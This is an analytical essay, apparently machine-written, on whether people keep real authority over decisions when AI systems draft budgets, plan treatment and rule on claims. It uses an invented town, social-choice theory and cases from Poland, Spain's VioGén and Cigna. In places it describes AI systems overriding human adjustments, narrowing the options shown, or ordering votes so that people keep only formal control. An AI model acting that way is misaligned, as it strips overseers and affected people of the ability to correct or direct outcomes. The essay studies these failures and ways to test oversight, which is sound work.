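# Meaningful human jurisdiction over decisions in AI-mediated societies

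## What is jurisdiction over a decision?

In law, jurisdiction is the authority of a court or government to rule on certain matters. More broadly, people have jurisdiction over a range of decisions when others recognise their authority to make them and their judgement can settle what happens in practice. Patients usually have jurisdiction over whether to undergo an operation, and an electorate may have it over taxes, through its representatives. If AI systems plan treatment, rule on claims and write budgets, people could lose most of their jurisdiction while keeping their legal rights and a comfortable living.

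In an invented town of 10,000 adults, the residents have every legal right that citizens of a liberal democracy have now, including the rights to vote, own property, speak freely, sue and refuse medical treatment. Each also receives a guaranteed income that covers housing, food and care. AI systems make most of the decisions. They allocate school places, draw up treatment plans at the clinic, rule on claims for extra benefits such as disability support, and draft the annual budget, which the elected councillors sign. The council bought each system because it was faster, cheaper or more accurate than the staff who had done the work. Nobody seized power, and most residents like the results.

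### Security, standing, jurisdiction and authorship

Take one resident, Marta, who is 58 and has severe arthritis in her hip. The clinic's system has planned an operation for March.

Marta has material security, which means reliable access to income, housing, care and safety, whoever provides them. The operation is free and her income will continue while she recovers. She also has legal standing, which means the law recognises her as a holder of rights who can bring a claim and have a court or tribunal hear it. For example, Marta can sue if the surgeon is careless.

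Whether she has jurisdiction depends on what happens when she disagrees. Suppose she would rather try a year of physiotherapy. The decision is hers if saying so is enough to make the clinic cancel the operation and book the physiotherapist, but not if the clinic notes her preference and the system returns the same plan. Even then, her right to refuse gives her jurisdiction over whether anyone operates on her, but not over what the clinic offers instead, which may be nothing.

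A person or group has authorship of a decision when it came from their own judgement, including some say over the question and the options. Marta might choose freely between two treatment plans after the system has discarded twenty others for reasons she never learns. Her choice settles which of the two she gets, so she has jurisdiction over that much. But she has little authorship, because she had no part in deciding what the treatment was for (less pain, say, or being able to garden again) or which plans were worth comparing.

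A person can have some of these four things without the others, in most combinations, but they usually occur together, so it is easy to take one as proof of another. A subsistence farmer may run every part of her own life and have no material security. Marta could write a careful treatment plan based entirely on her own judgement, and the clinic could file it unread. She would have authorship of a proposal but no jurisdiction over the outcome. She could also settle the matter without much judgement by tossing a coin to choose between the clinic's two plans.

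Authorship of a decision needs a modest definition, because nobody could meet a strict one. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli argues that people are never wholly independent sources of their choices and that autonomy comes in degrees, depending on a person's body, company and surroundings. He cites experiments at Lund University in which researchers asked participants to pick the more attractive of the faces they saw, then handed them one they had not picked. Most participants missed the switch and explained a choice they had never made. This is good evidence that people's accounts of their own reasons can be unreliable, but weaker evidence against authorship, since the participants did prefer one face before the switch. Cavalli wants to keep legal protections such as informed consent to medical treatment, which he considers achievements worth defending even though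 he thinks the fully self-governing individual behind them is a fiction.

### Four kinds of legal right

The residents could keep every legal right and still lack authority over their lives, partly because the word "right" covers several different legal relations. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated four of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005, revised 2025) reports that his analysis is widely accepted. Each kind of right corresponds to a position that someone else holds.

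| Kind of right | What the holder has | Position of the other party | Example in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone owes her a duty | A duty | The council must pay Marta her income each month |
| Liberty (or privilege) | She has no duty to refrain from an action | No claim that she refrain | Marta may paint her front door red |
| Power | She can change her own or another person's legal position | A liability, meaning exposure to that change | By consenting, Marta permits a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault |
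| Immunity | Others cannot change her legal position in some respect | A disability, meaning the lack of a power | The council cannot take away Marta's vote |

Claims and liberties concern what people must or may do, while powers and immunities concern who can change those duties and permissions. Rights can also be divided into active and passive. Liberties and powers are active rights, which concern what the holder herself does, while claims and immunities are passive rights, which concern what other people must do or cannot do. Marta's income is a claim, so the council owes it to her every month even if she does nothing all year. A society could therefore give its members many well-protected claims and immunities and still leave them very little to do.

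A claim protects an interest of the holder, such as Marta's interest in eating. Interest theorists think this is what rights are for, so Marta's right to treatment is fulfilled if she receives good treatment, whoever chose it. Will theorists think the function of a right is to give its holder control over another person's duty, which makes her, in the words of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, "a small scale sovereign". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes well-known problems with both theories. The interest theory has difficulty with the rights of office-holders, because a judge can sentence a convict to prison, and no interest of the judge's could justify that power. The will theory cannot recognise a right that its holder is unable to waive, such as the right not to be a slave, and it leaves infants with no rights at all. Some of its defenders answer that parents exercise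 an infant's control on the infant's behalf. An AI system that exercised Marta's powers for her would put her in the same position as the infant, even though she can exercise them herself.

The will theory does not quite support a complaint about the town, although it seems the obvious basis for one. The theory requires legal control, and the residents have it. Marta can give or withhold consent, and the councillors can adopt or reject a budget.

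### Powers that exist only on paper

COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, distinguishes legal powers from political, physical and technological ones because legal powers create new facts that the legal order recognises, such as a marriage or a debt. Lindahl and Reidhav (2017), in *Legal Power*, add that someone exercises a legal power only when showing an intention to produce a legal effect is essential to producing it. They distinguish having such a power from having permission to use it and from being able to produce the effect in practice.

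The town's budget fits this account. The system's draft, however good, has no legal force until the councillors sign it and thereby show that they intend it to bind. In law, the councillors make the budget. But suppose the draft runs to 900 pages and arrives three days before the vote. The council let its finance staff go years ago, and nobody left can work out what an amendment would cost. One year, a majority votes to reject the draft. Under the town's standing rules, the draft then takes effect as an interim budget until the council adopts another, which it has no means of writing. The councillors have used their power and changed the legal position, since an interim budget differs in law from an adopted one, but all the money still goes where the system proposed.

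The reverse also happens. An engineer at the firm that supplies the budget system might set how heavily it weighs road repairs against libraries, and so shape spending for a decade, without holding any power under the town's constitution. The engineer would have influence, perhaps a great deal of it, but not jurisdiction, because nobody recognises the engineer as entitled to decide. To have jurisdiction, a person must both be recognised as entitled to decide, as the councillors are, and affect the outcome, as the engineer does.

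Even if the councillors passed many budgets in a row without amendment, that alone would not prove they had lost their jurisdiction. They might agree with the drafts and still be able to change them. Distinguishing agreement from an inability to change the drafts requires testing what would have happened if the councillors had judged differently.

### My treatment and our budget

Personal jurisdiction covers decisions that one person's judgement can settle, usually because they concern that person's own body, home or time, as with Marta's decision about her hip. Collective jurisdiction covers decisions that a group settles together, by voting or through representatives, such as the town's budget.

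Each adult in the town has one vote among 10,000, and it elects councillors rather than deciding how much to spend on roads. A resident who says her opinion makes no difference to the budget may be right, but she would very likely have been right before the town bought any software, so her lack of individual effect is not a sign that anything has gone wrong. The residents' jurisdiction depends on whether together, acting through their council, they could have obtained a different budget if enough of them had wanted one.

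School admissions involve both personal and collective jurisdiction. If ninety families want sixty places at one school, no family can have authority over who gets in. Parents can have personal jurisdiction over where they apply, and the town can have collective jurisdiction over whether applicants are ranked by distance, siblings or lottery. Benefit claims are different because claimants never had authority over their own claims, which officials decided. When an AI system takes over an official's work, the claimant loses no jurisdiction. The official loses some, and the town may too, if its council could instruct and dismiss officials but cannot do the same with the system. Any estimate of how much authority people could lose to AI has to start with who held it before. In large modern states, most people did not hold the authority over most public decisions.

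More of one kind of jurisdiction does not make up for less of the other. A second vote on the budget would be poor compensation to Marta for losing her say over how her hip is treated. The two kinds can also conflict. If the residents voted that everyone must follow the clinic's plans, they would be using collective jurisdiction to abolish a personal one. Marta would need an immunity against this, a rule that prevents the council from taking away her right to give or refuse consent.

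### Algocracy

The worry about such arrangements predates current AI systems. The legal philosopher John Danaher stated it early and carefully in *The threat of algocracy* (2016). He took the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who had used it for organisations in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do, much as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. Danaher used the term neutrally. He was concerned with the ordinary growth of systems that gather and sort the information on which governments act, rather than with computers seizing power.

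Danaher borrowed a scheme from the debate on military drones to describe how involved people remain. In a tax office with a human in the loop, an algorithm picks out people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, the system runs constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. With humans out of the loop, nobody checks what the system does. He noted that officials may have little real control in the first two arrangements if the system relies on patterns too complex for them to understand, because they are poorly placed to second-guess it.

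Most public concern at the time was about hiddenness, the covert collection of personal data. Danaher thought that opacity was at least as serious. He argued that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens legitimacy by narrowing the room for both. His example was Amazon warehouses where software shelves each item wherever there is space, so that unrelated goods sit side by side. The workers know roughly why the system exists, but they cannot find anything without it. Danaher argued that such a general understanding would not be enough in public life, because people under coercive authority must be able to examine and challenge the factors that drive a decision.

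Danaher's argument conflates understanding a decision with participating effectively in it. If the town's budget system explained every line of its draft in plain language, residents could understand the budget completely and still have no means of changing it. Voters with only a slight grasp of public finance have often voted governments out. Jurisdiction means participating effectively, and understanding mainly helps people do so. The argument also covers only public decisions that bind people by force, so it doesn't directly apply to the case of Marta's hip.

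He doubted that dismantling these systems would be morally better than keeping them. Understaffed revenue agencies can use them to catch tax evaders, algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields, and a well-built system might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, though designers can build their own biases into the code. He also doubted that human review would restore what the systems take away. His later chapter *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that algorithmic government can both free people and enslave them. Others have since extended the worry beyond public administration to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps.

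### Three questions about the town

It is unclear whether the combination can exist and last. Marta relies on the council to pay her income and on the courts to hear her case and enforce the law, and both might behave differently once residents had little influence over them.

What counts as human judgement changing an outcome? Neither the councillors' signatures nor a vote to reject the draft changed where any money went, although the signatures satisfy the law and the vote looks like control.

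If the town is stable, incomes are safe and the systems decide well, an interest theorist may find nothing missing, and a resident who always dreaded budget meetings may see only a gain. Appealing to human rights does not settle whether protecting rights and welfare is enough. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues that human rights presuppose answers to disputed questions, including what autonomy requires and what it means to be free, and that they become mere aspirations where nobody can identify who owes the duty. He would require meaningful human accountability in criminal justice, immigration and other coercive uses of state power, and would forbid governments to delegate it. That requirement would cover the town's tribunals and police, but it would leave open who should plan Marta's treatment and whether the councillors should write the budget themselves.

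## When does human judgement change an outcome?

When the town's councillors voted down the draft budget, the money went where it would have gone if they had approved it. That is a reason to think they had lost control of spending, and it suggests a general test. A person's judgement made a difference to a decision if, had she judged differently while everyone else acted as before, the result would have changed in the direction she would then have wanted.

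The test concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, so a council that has approved every draft may still pass it. Whether a judgement changes the outcome also depends on what counts as the outcome, because the councillors' vote changed the budget's legal status but not the spending. A person can also change an outcome without directing it. If the clinic's system responded to every objection from Marta by picking another plan at random, her objections would change her treatment but give her no say in which plan she got.

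Someone can fail the test without noticing. Suppose the clinic's software silently replaces Marta's choice with the recommended plan whenever the two differ. If she wants the recommended plan every year, she always gets what she chose. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this in 1969 to argue that people can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. He may be right about responsibility, since Marta chose the plan for her own reasons and the software never intervened. But she has no jurisdiction over her treatment, because she could not have obtained a different one.

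### Being decisive over a pair of alternatives

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions, has a more exact version of the test. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1970), starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. Sen thought a society should let you choose the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back, even if most of your neighbours would choose differently for you.

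He expressed this through pairs of outcomes. Let x and y be two complete descriptions of how things could stand in a society, identical except for something private to one person, such as the colour of her walls. In the version that Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, set out, she is decisive over x and y if both of these hold:

- when she strictly prefers x to y, society must not choose y if x is available;
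- when she strictly prefers y to x, society must not choose x if y is available.

What other people prefer makes no difference.

Sen required only that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, and proved that even this can conflict with giving people what they unanimously want. In his example, there is one copy of a racy book and two men, one of them a prude. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to the other man, who might enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If the prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, he won't be the reader, and if the other man decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, it won't go unread. That leaves the other man with the book, although both would rather the prude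 had it. A system that always carried out unanimous preferences, including preferences about other people's private lives, would therefore sometimes have to take private choices away.

Sen's definition restricts which outcomes society may choose but does not require the person to do anything. If the clinic's system always worked out which plan Marta preferred and followed it, she would count as decisive even if she never told anyone her preference. Sen later defended this as "indirect liberty".

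Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that Sen's definition often clashes with the ordinary idea of a right. In a standard example from this debate, Anna and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one. Anna's favourite outcome is that both wear white, and her least favourite is that she wears white and Ben wears blue. She doesn't know what he will wear, so she avoids that risk by wearing blue. Ben wears white. Anna would have preferred that both wore white, and only the colour of her own shirt would have had to change. By Sen's definition her right has therefore been violated, even though she chose her shirt freely and nobody interfered.

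Their alternative describes a right through a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions. The game form does not include preferences. Anna has the right if she may wear either shirt and others have a duty not to stop or punish her.

Game forms also show when a choice is empty. Let g(a, b) be the outcome when Marta does a and everyone else does b. Her choice between a and another action, a′, is pivotal if g(a, b) differs from g(a′, b), given what the others actually do. The choice is empty if the two outcomes are the same whatever the others do. For example, a clinic gives her an empty choice if it records her request for physiotherapy but prints the same plan it would have printed anyway. Sen replied that game forms leave open how a society decides which actions each person may take. In the town, the designers of the clinic's software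 partly decide this, and they also decide which outcome follows from each action.

### Votes that are never pivotal

Voting rules can also leave a voter with little or no power to change the outcome. The Banzhaf index measures each voter's share of that power. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf, after whom it is named, reached it independently in the 1960s. The calculation considers every combination of yes votes that would pass a proposal. A voter is critical in a combination if the proposal would fail without her vote. Her index is the number of combinations in which she is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

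Suppose a town panel decides disability claims. An AI system has three votes, two residents have one each, and a claim needs three votes to succeed. Four combinations pass a claim: the AI alone, the AI with either resident, and all three together. The AI is critical in all four because the residents have only two votes between them, and neither resident is critical in any. The residents attend, deliberate and cast two-fifths of the votes, but their votes can never change a result.

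Raising the quota changes their position without touching anybody's votes.

| Votes needed | Combinations that pass a claim | AI critical in | Each resident critical in | Index of the AI | Index of each resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of four, the residents can block a claim if they both oppose it, but they cannot pass one that the AI opposes. With a quota of five, any one of the three can block a claim alone. The value of blocking depends on what happens after a block. On this panel, a blocked claim leaves the claimant without the money, while in the council chamber, a rejected budget brought the system's draft into force.

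The calculation gives equal weight to every combination of votes, so it describes the rule and does not reflect how people vote under it. With a quota of five, each resident would have an index of one third even if both always copied the AI.

### Eight overrides in a thousand

Counting overrides, the cases in which people depart from what the system recommended, reveals less than it seems to about whether people use the power they have.

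Suppose a benefits officer reviews 1,000 recommendations and overrides 8 of them, a rate of 0.8%. How much her judgement mattered depends on how often she would have decided differently on her own. If she would have done so in 60 cases, including the 8 she overrode, her own view took effect in 8 of 60, or about 13%. If she would have done so only in those 8, it took effect every time. An officer who gives way in most disagreements can therefore have the same override rate as one who rarely disagrees but never gives way, so the rate alone cannot show how much human review achieves.

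Giving way is sometimes reasonable. In some of the other 52 cases, the officer may have changed her mind for a reason she would stand by, such as a medical letter that she missed and the system picked up. In others, she may have been tired or unwilling to do the paperwork. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that holding reviewers accountable can backfire. A reviewer who has to file a report after every override, and doubts that she can explain herself well, may let a recommendation stand.

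The council could learn more by recording the officer's judgement before she sees the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues discuss this as a remedy for anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards a figure they have just seen. A judge who has read that a defendant is at high risk of reoffending notices more of the evidence that fits that prediction. The council could hide the recommendation in 200 randomly chosen cases until the officer has written down her decision. It should then find about 12 disagreements if she differs from the system in 60 cases per 1,000, and about 2 if she differs in 8. It could then show her the recommendation and ask for a reason whenever she changes her decision. This takes staff time, and people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first.

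The council could also test whether an officer reads the files by adding 40 invented claims to her caseload, with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If she catches nearly all of them, she is reading the files, which suggests that the system persuaded her in many of the 52 cases. If she catches five, she is probably deferring to it. But the test works only where there is a known right answer, so it cannot show whether she would apply her own view of how generous the town should be to a borderline claimant.

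The officer's overrides also have to remain in force after she enters them. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that letting algorithms overrule human adjustments defeats the purpose of human control. If the officer disagreed with the system in 60 cases and overrode it in eight, but a later fraud check reversed four of those overrides, her judgement would have changed the claimant's payment in 4 of the 60 cases, or about 7%.

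### Control before the decision

Even an officer who judges every file for herself does not decide which claims reach her or which questions are on the claim form. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that researchers who study only who wins open disputes miss much of the power in a community. People also exercise power when they shape values and procedures so that only issues harmless to them come up for decision. The paper imagines a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, or expect them to bury his proposal in a committee. A researcher who studied the minutes would find no dispute and therefore no exercise of power.

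Whoever sets the order of votes can sometimes choose the winner, even though the voters decide each one. Suppose three councillors have to spend a surplus on the library, the roads or the swimming pool. One ranks them library, roads, pool. Another ranks them roads, pool, library, and the last ranks them pool, library, roads. In head-to-head votes, the library beats the roads by two to one, the roads beat the pool, and the pool beats the library. If an AI system schedules the library against the roads and then the winner against the pool, the pool wins. Starting with roads against pool gives the money to the library, and starting with pool against library gives it to the roads. In every vote, either councillor on the winning side could change the result by switching sides, yet the schedule determines the final outcome. This requires majority preferences that form a cycle, as they do here,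 and councillors who vote sincerely in each round without anticipating how the schedule will affect the outcome.

A system can limit a person's choice by leaving options out, whatever that person prefers. The clinic's system considered 22 plans for Marta's hip and showed her two. The 22 plans form 231 pairs, and she is decisive over one of them. That would satisfy Sen, who required only one pair. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to computerised decision support, takes its title from a complaint that the AI "only shows me one road".

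In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, KunYuan, the founder of a small AI research company in Singapore, distinguishes formal from substantive participation in decisions. People participate formally when they have a visible role, such as signing or clicking a button to confirm. They participate substantively when they understand the process, form a judgement and influence the outcome. In one of the essay's examples, a manager opens a briefing in which AI has sorted the overnight data, dropped some anomalies as unimportant and ranked several plans by expected return. She picks a plan, and the log records that a human decided. In another, a judge revises a draft opinion after a system has matched the precedents and ordered the statutes, but cannot see which precedents the system left out. KunYuan concludes that people can be "in the loop" without exercising judgement.

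Long before AI, managers relied on briefings from staff and judges relied on clerks. KunYuan considers a related objection, that calculators and navigation systems also replaced human abilities. He replies that their users already knew what they wanted to calculate or where they wanted to go, whereas a language model can define the problem before anyone has thought about it. This reply is fair for calculators but weaker for clerks, who have always framed problems for the people they serve. It matters more whether the manager can send the briefing back. If she can ask what her analysts left out, add her own plan and have them cost it properly, she has some control over the framing, and the same would be true if the analysts were software. KunYuan accepts that an unusually vigilant manager could return to the raw data, but expects most to lack the incentive. How many would do so is an empirical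 question, and the essay illustrates it with scenes but doesn't measure it.

Narrowing the options can also improve decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers, calibrated to contain the right one with a chosen probability, and refer the case to a person only when the set has more than one answer. For certain tasks, the person and system together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set. A radiologist might sensibly accept that restriction when reading scans, but it would be harder to defend for decisions about the aims of a treatment, because there is no correct answer to calibrate the set against.

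Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the point to aims. A firm trains a hiring system on its past records to predict "high performers", and a recruiter works through the ranked shortlist. She may override any ranking, and the firm encourages her to. But she takes over a definition of merit she never examined, so Walton says she controls the decision without authoring it. He would ask who set the aim, the standard and the checks, and whether anyone could reopen them in the case at hand. Recruiters also inherited their employers' definitions of merit before hiring software existed, so the recruiter may have lost little. The firm would have lost more if a manager used to argue about what counted as merit and now nobody does.

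### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably only if she meets four conditions, each of which they accept in degrees:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking.
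- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, the actions open to her and their likely effects.
- Self-control: she can decide on any available course and follow it through, which an exhausted or hopelessly bored person cannot.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for.

A broken stop button fails the condition of causal power. Sterz and colleagues call it a pseudo-option and distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. The town's councillors lack causal power over spending because, under the interim rule, rejecting the draft brings it into force. They also lack epistemic access because they have three days to read 900 pages. A better summary would not give their vote any effect on spending. Repealing the interim rule would let them stop the draft, but they still could not tell which parts to reject.

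Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as together sufficient for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has the right intentions. Some evidence suggests that people notice when they lack a meaningful choice. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These were feelings about a single dramatic failure, and a benefits officer who rarely learns what happened to a claimant has much less information for judging whether their choices are meaningful.

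Effective oversight differs from jurisdiction in that it requires fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. They count him as ineffective because he uses the post against its purpose, even though his judgement changes many outcomes. Their verdict is right for an official who holds power on other people's behalf, but it would be wrong for Marta, who may refuse the operation out of stubbornness or superstition and does not have to justify her refusal.

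### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which nearly everyone wanted such control but few could define it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this process to include machines, and from this they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

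Tracking requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. A system can be right without tracking anything relevant. One image classifier did well at sorting wolves from huskies in its test photographs, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A budget system could likewise match a council's wishes without tracking them. If the councillors had favoured spending on roads for ten years and the system copied past budgets, its drafts would suit them only until they wanted something different, such as reopening the library.

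Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody is in control because neither group meets both conditions.

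Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful control over a weapon does not always require an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. In the town's school example, the council might choose to rank applicants by distance, with a lottery for ties, and let software allocate every place without human review. If changing the rule would change who gets in, the council's judgement determines the outcome. Having an official approve each allocation after a four-second glance would add very little judgement. People can therefore keep jurisdiction over decisions they never see, as long as they set the rule, can find out how it works in practice and can change it.

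Under this account, a system must track human reasons, but these may be the reasons of designers, legislators or operators, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack she wanted, satisfies both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they treat control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. So the town's budget could be under meaningful human control if the system tracked the priorities of the supplier's engineer, who understood it and accepted responsibility for it, even though the residents would have no jurisdiction over their budget.

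### Power over trifles

A person could pass every test so far in matters that hardly affect her life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Autonomy requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To explain what makes a range adequate, Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, unable to climb out or call for help. He has enough food and does not suffer once he gets used to the place. He can decide whether to eat now or a little later, when to sleep, and whether to scratch his left ear.

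Raz imagined a man of sound mind whom nobody coerces. The man decides hundreds of small matters a day, no one ever overrides him, and he has bare material security. Yet he has almost no authorship of his life, because none of his choices affects how the rest of it goes. Raz paired him with a woman on an island where a fierce animal constantly hunts her. Every choice she makes is a matter of life and death, so she never gets to think about anything else. Raz concluded that people need some options with lasting effects and some with slight ones. The options also have to differ from one another, since someone choosing among a hundred identical houses has hardly any choice.

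Jurisdiction can't be measured by counting decisions. The clinic might ask Marta to choose her appointment time, her meals and the colour of her room, and log forty decisions in a week. Those would not make up for never letting her choose between surgery and physiotherapy. There is no agreed scale for weighing decisions, but it helps to ask which ones determine what she can choose later. Her treatment could affect whether she can walk comfortably in five years, and therefore where she lives and how she spends her days, while the colour of her room stops mattering when she goes home.

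Some people want to make few decisions, and a monk may make hardly more in a day than the man in the pit. But the monk chose the monastery when he could have lived differently, and he can usually leave.

### One vote among 10,000

If jurisdiction means being able to change a result, voters seem to have almost none. Nozick, whose theory of knowledge the tracking condition draws on, made this point in the "Tale of the Slave", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the tale, you are a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master becomes kinder, then lets his slaves work in the city in return for three-sevenths of their wages. Later he lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what to take from you and what to forbid you to do. They allow you to join their discussions, and then to cast a vote that they will count only if they are tied. Finally they count your vote with the rest, but it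 still changes the result only if the others are tied. Nozick asked which step made it no longer the tale of a slave.

A single vote is unlikely to decide a large referendum. Suppose a town's 10,000 adults all vote on reopening the library, and the proposal needs 5,001 votes to pass. One resident's vote is most likely to settle the matter if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, and even then the chance is about 0.8%, or 1 in 125. If each of the others is 55% likely to vote yes, the chance is far below one in a trillion.

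The usual reply is that people can decide together what none of them can decide alone. Suppose residents vote 6,000 to 4,000 against reopening the library. No single vote decided the result, but the library would have reopened if 1,001 of the no voters had switched. On the disability panel with a quota of three, both residents can agree on a claim, argue for it as well as anyone could, and still lose. Voters in an ordinary referendum therefore pass the counterfactual test as a group, but the panel's residents do not.

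The reply does not answer every part of Nozick's tale. The 10,000 also decide which risky pursuits you may take up and what happens to your earnings, and sharing in their power does not give you power over your own life.

Joint power also has to be usable. The 1,001 residents need some way to find out that they agree and to get the question onto a ballot. If the town's systems choose which questions go to a referendum and never list the library, it would stay shut even if 9,000 residents wanted it open.

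## Do human reviewers change automated decisions?

Governments and companies often respond to worries about automation by giving a person the last word. A caseworker, police officer or doctor sees what the system recommends and may decide otherwise. Many of these reviewers hardly ever do, and a low override rate has three possible causes:

- Agreement: the reviewer examined the case and shares the system's view, either because she reached it herself or because the system persuaded her.
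- Deference: she accepted the recommendation without forming a view of her own, or without acting on the one she had.
- Lack of time or authority: she could not examine the case properly, or her disagreement would not have changed the result.

A reviewer who leaves an automated decision unchanged because they agree with it or defer to the system may still be able to change it, unlike one who lacks the time or authority. Counting overrides does not distinguish these reasons, but other research designs can detect some of them.

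| What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count overrides | How often reviewers depart from the system | Why they do not depart from it more often |
| Log the time spent and the files opened | Whether reviewers could have examined the cases | Whether they would have agreed if they had |
| Plant wrong advice and compare with a group that gets correct advice | How far wrong advice worsens decisions | What happens where no answer is plainly right |
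| Record a reviewer's decision before showing the advice | How often the two disagree, and how often she gives way | Whether she gave way for a good reason, unless the right answer is known |
| Show recommendations in some cases and not in others | How far a recommendation changes decisions | Whether it persuades reviewers or protects them from blame |
| Compare outcomes with what the system alone would have produced | Whether overrides improve results | Why reviewers accepted the other recommendations |

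### Poland, Spain and Cigna

In May 2014, the Polish labour ministry introduced a scoring system for unemployed people. It placed each person in one of three categories, which determined what help they could get from the local labour office, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. Staff interviewed people at a computer, and an algorithm worked out the category. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people fell into the first category, 65% into the second and 33% into the third.

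Counting the categories that clerks changed afterwards would be a poor measure of their influence. For one interview question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, the software accepted only 22 set answers. A clerk could affect the score by choosing between two answers that both roughly fitted, and this would not be recorded as an override. But if the real obstacle was not on the list, neither the clerk nor the claimant could make it affect the score. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling shut large numbers of people out of employment programmes and denied them a right of appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal. Poland used the tool until 2019.

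Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a form with 39 items covering topics such as weapons, jealousy and the victim's dependence on the man. A formula turns the answers into a score, which officers can in theory raise, and the protection a woman receives depends on the result.

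Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that police officers keep VioGén's automatic risk score in 95% of cases, and concludes that they were leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas reverse engineered the system from outside, with a foundation that supports abused women, after the Spanish ministry did not take up repeated offers of a free internal audit. In a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, officials gave a similar figure and said that they train police to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. The newspaper also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, VioGén had scored 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

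These deaths show that some low scores were badly wrong, but not that officers defer to the scores. The review covered only women who were killed, so it cannot show how often low scores are wrong. Spain's interior ministry says that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm, so an officer who judged every case carefully might still accept most low scores. Officers also use their judgement when they fill in the form, before VioGén produces a score. To find out whether officers defer, the ministry would need to record their own risk estimates before they see VioGén's.

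The evidence about the American health insurer Cigna is clearer because its records include how long doctors spent on claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained documents about PxDx, a system that compares the test or procedure on a claim with a list of those Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Laws in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

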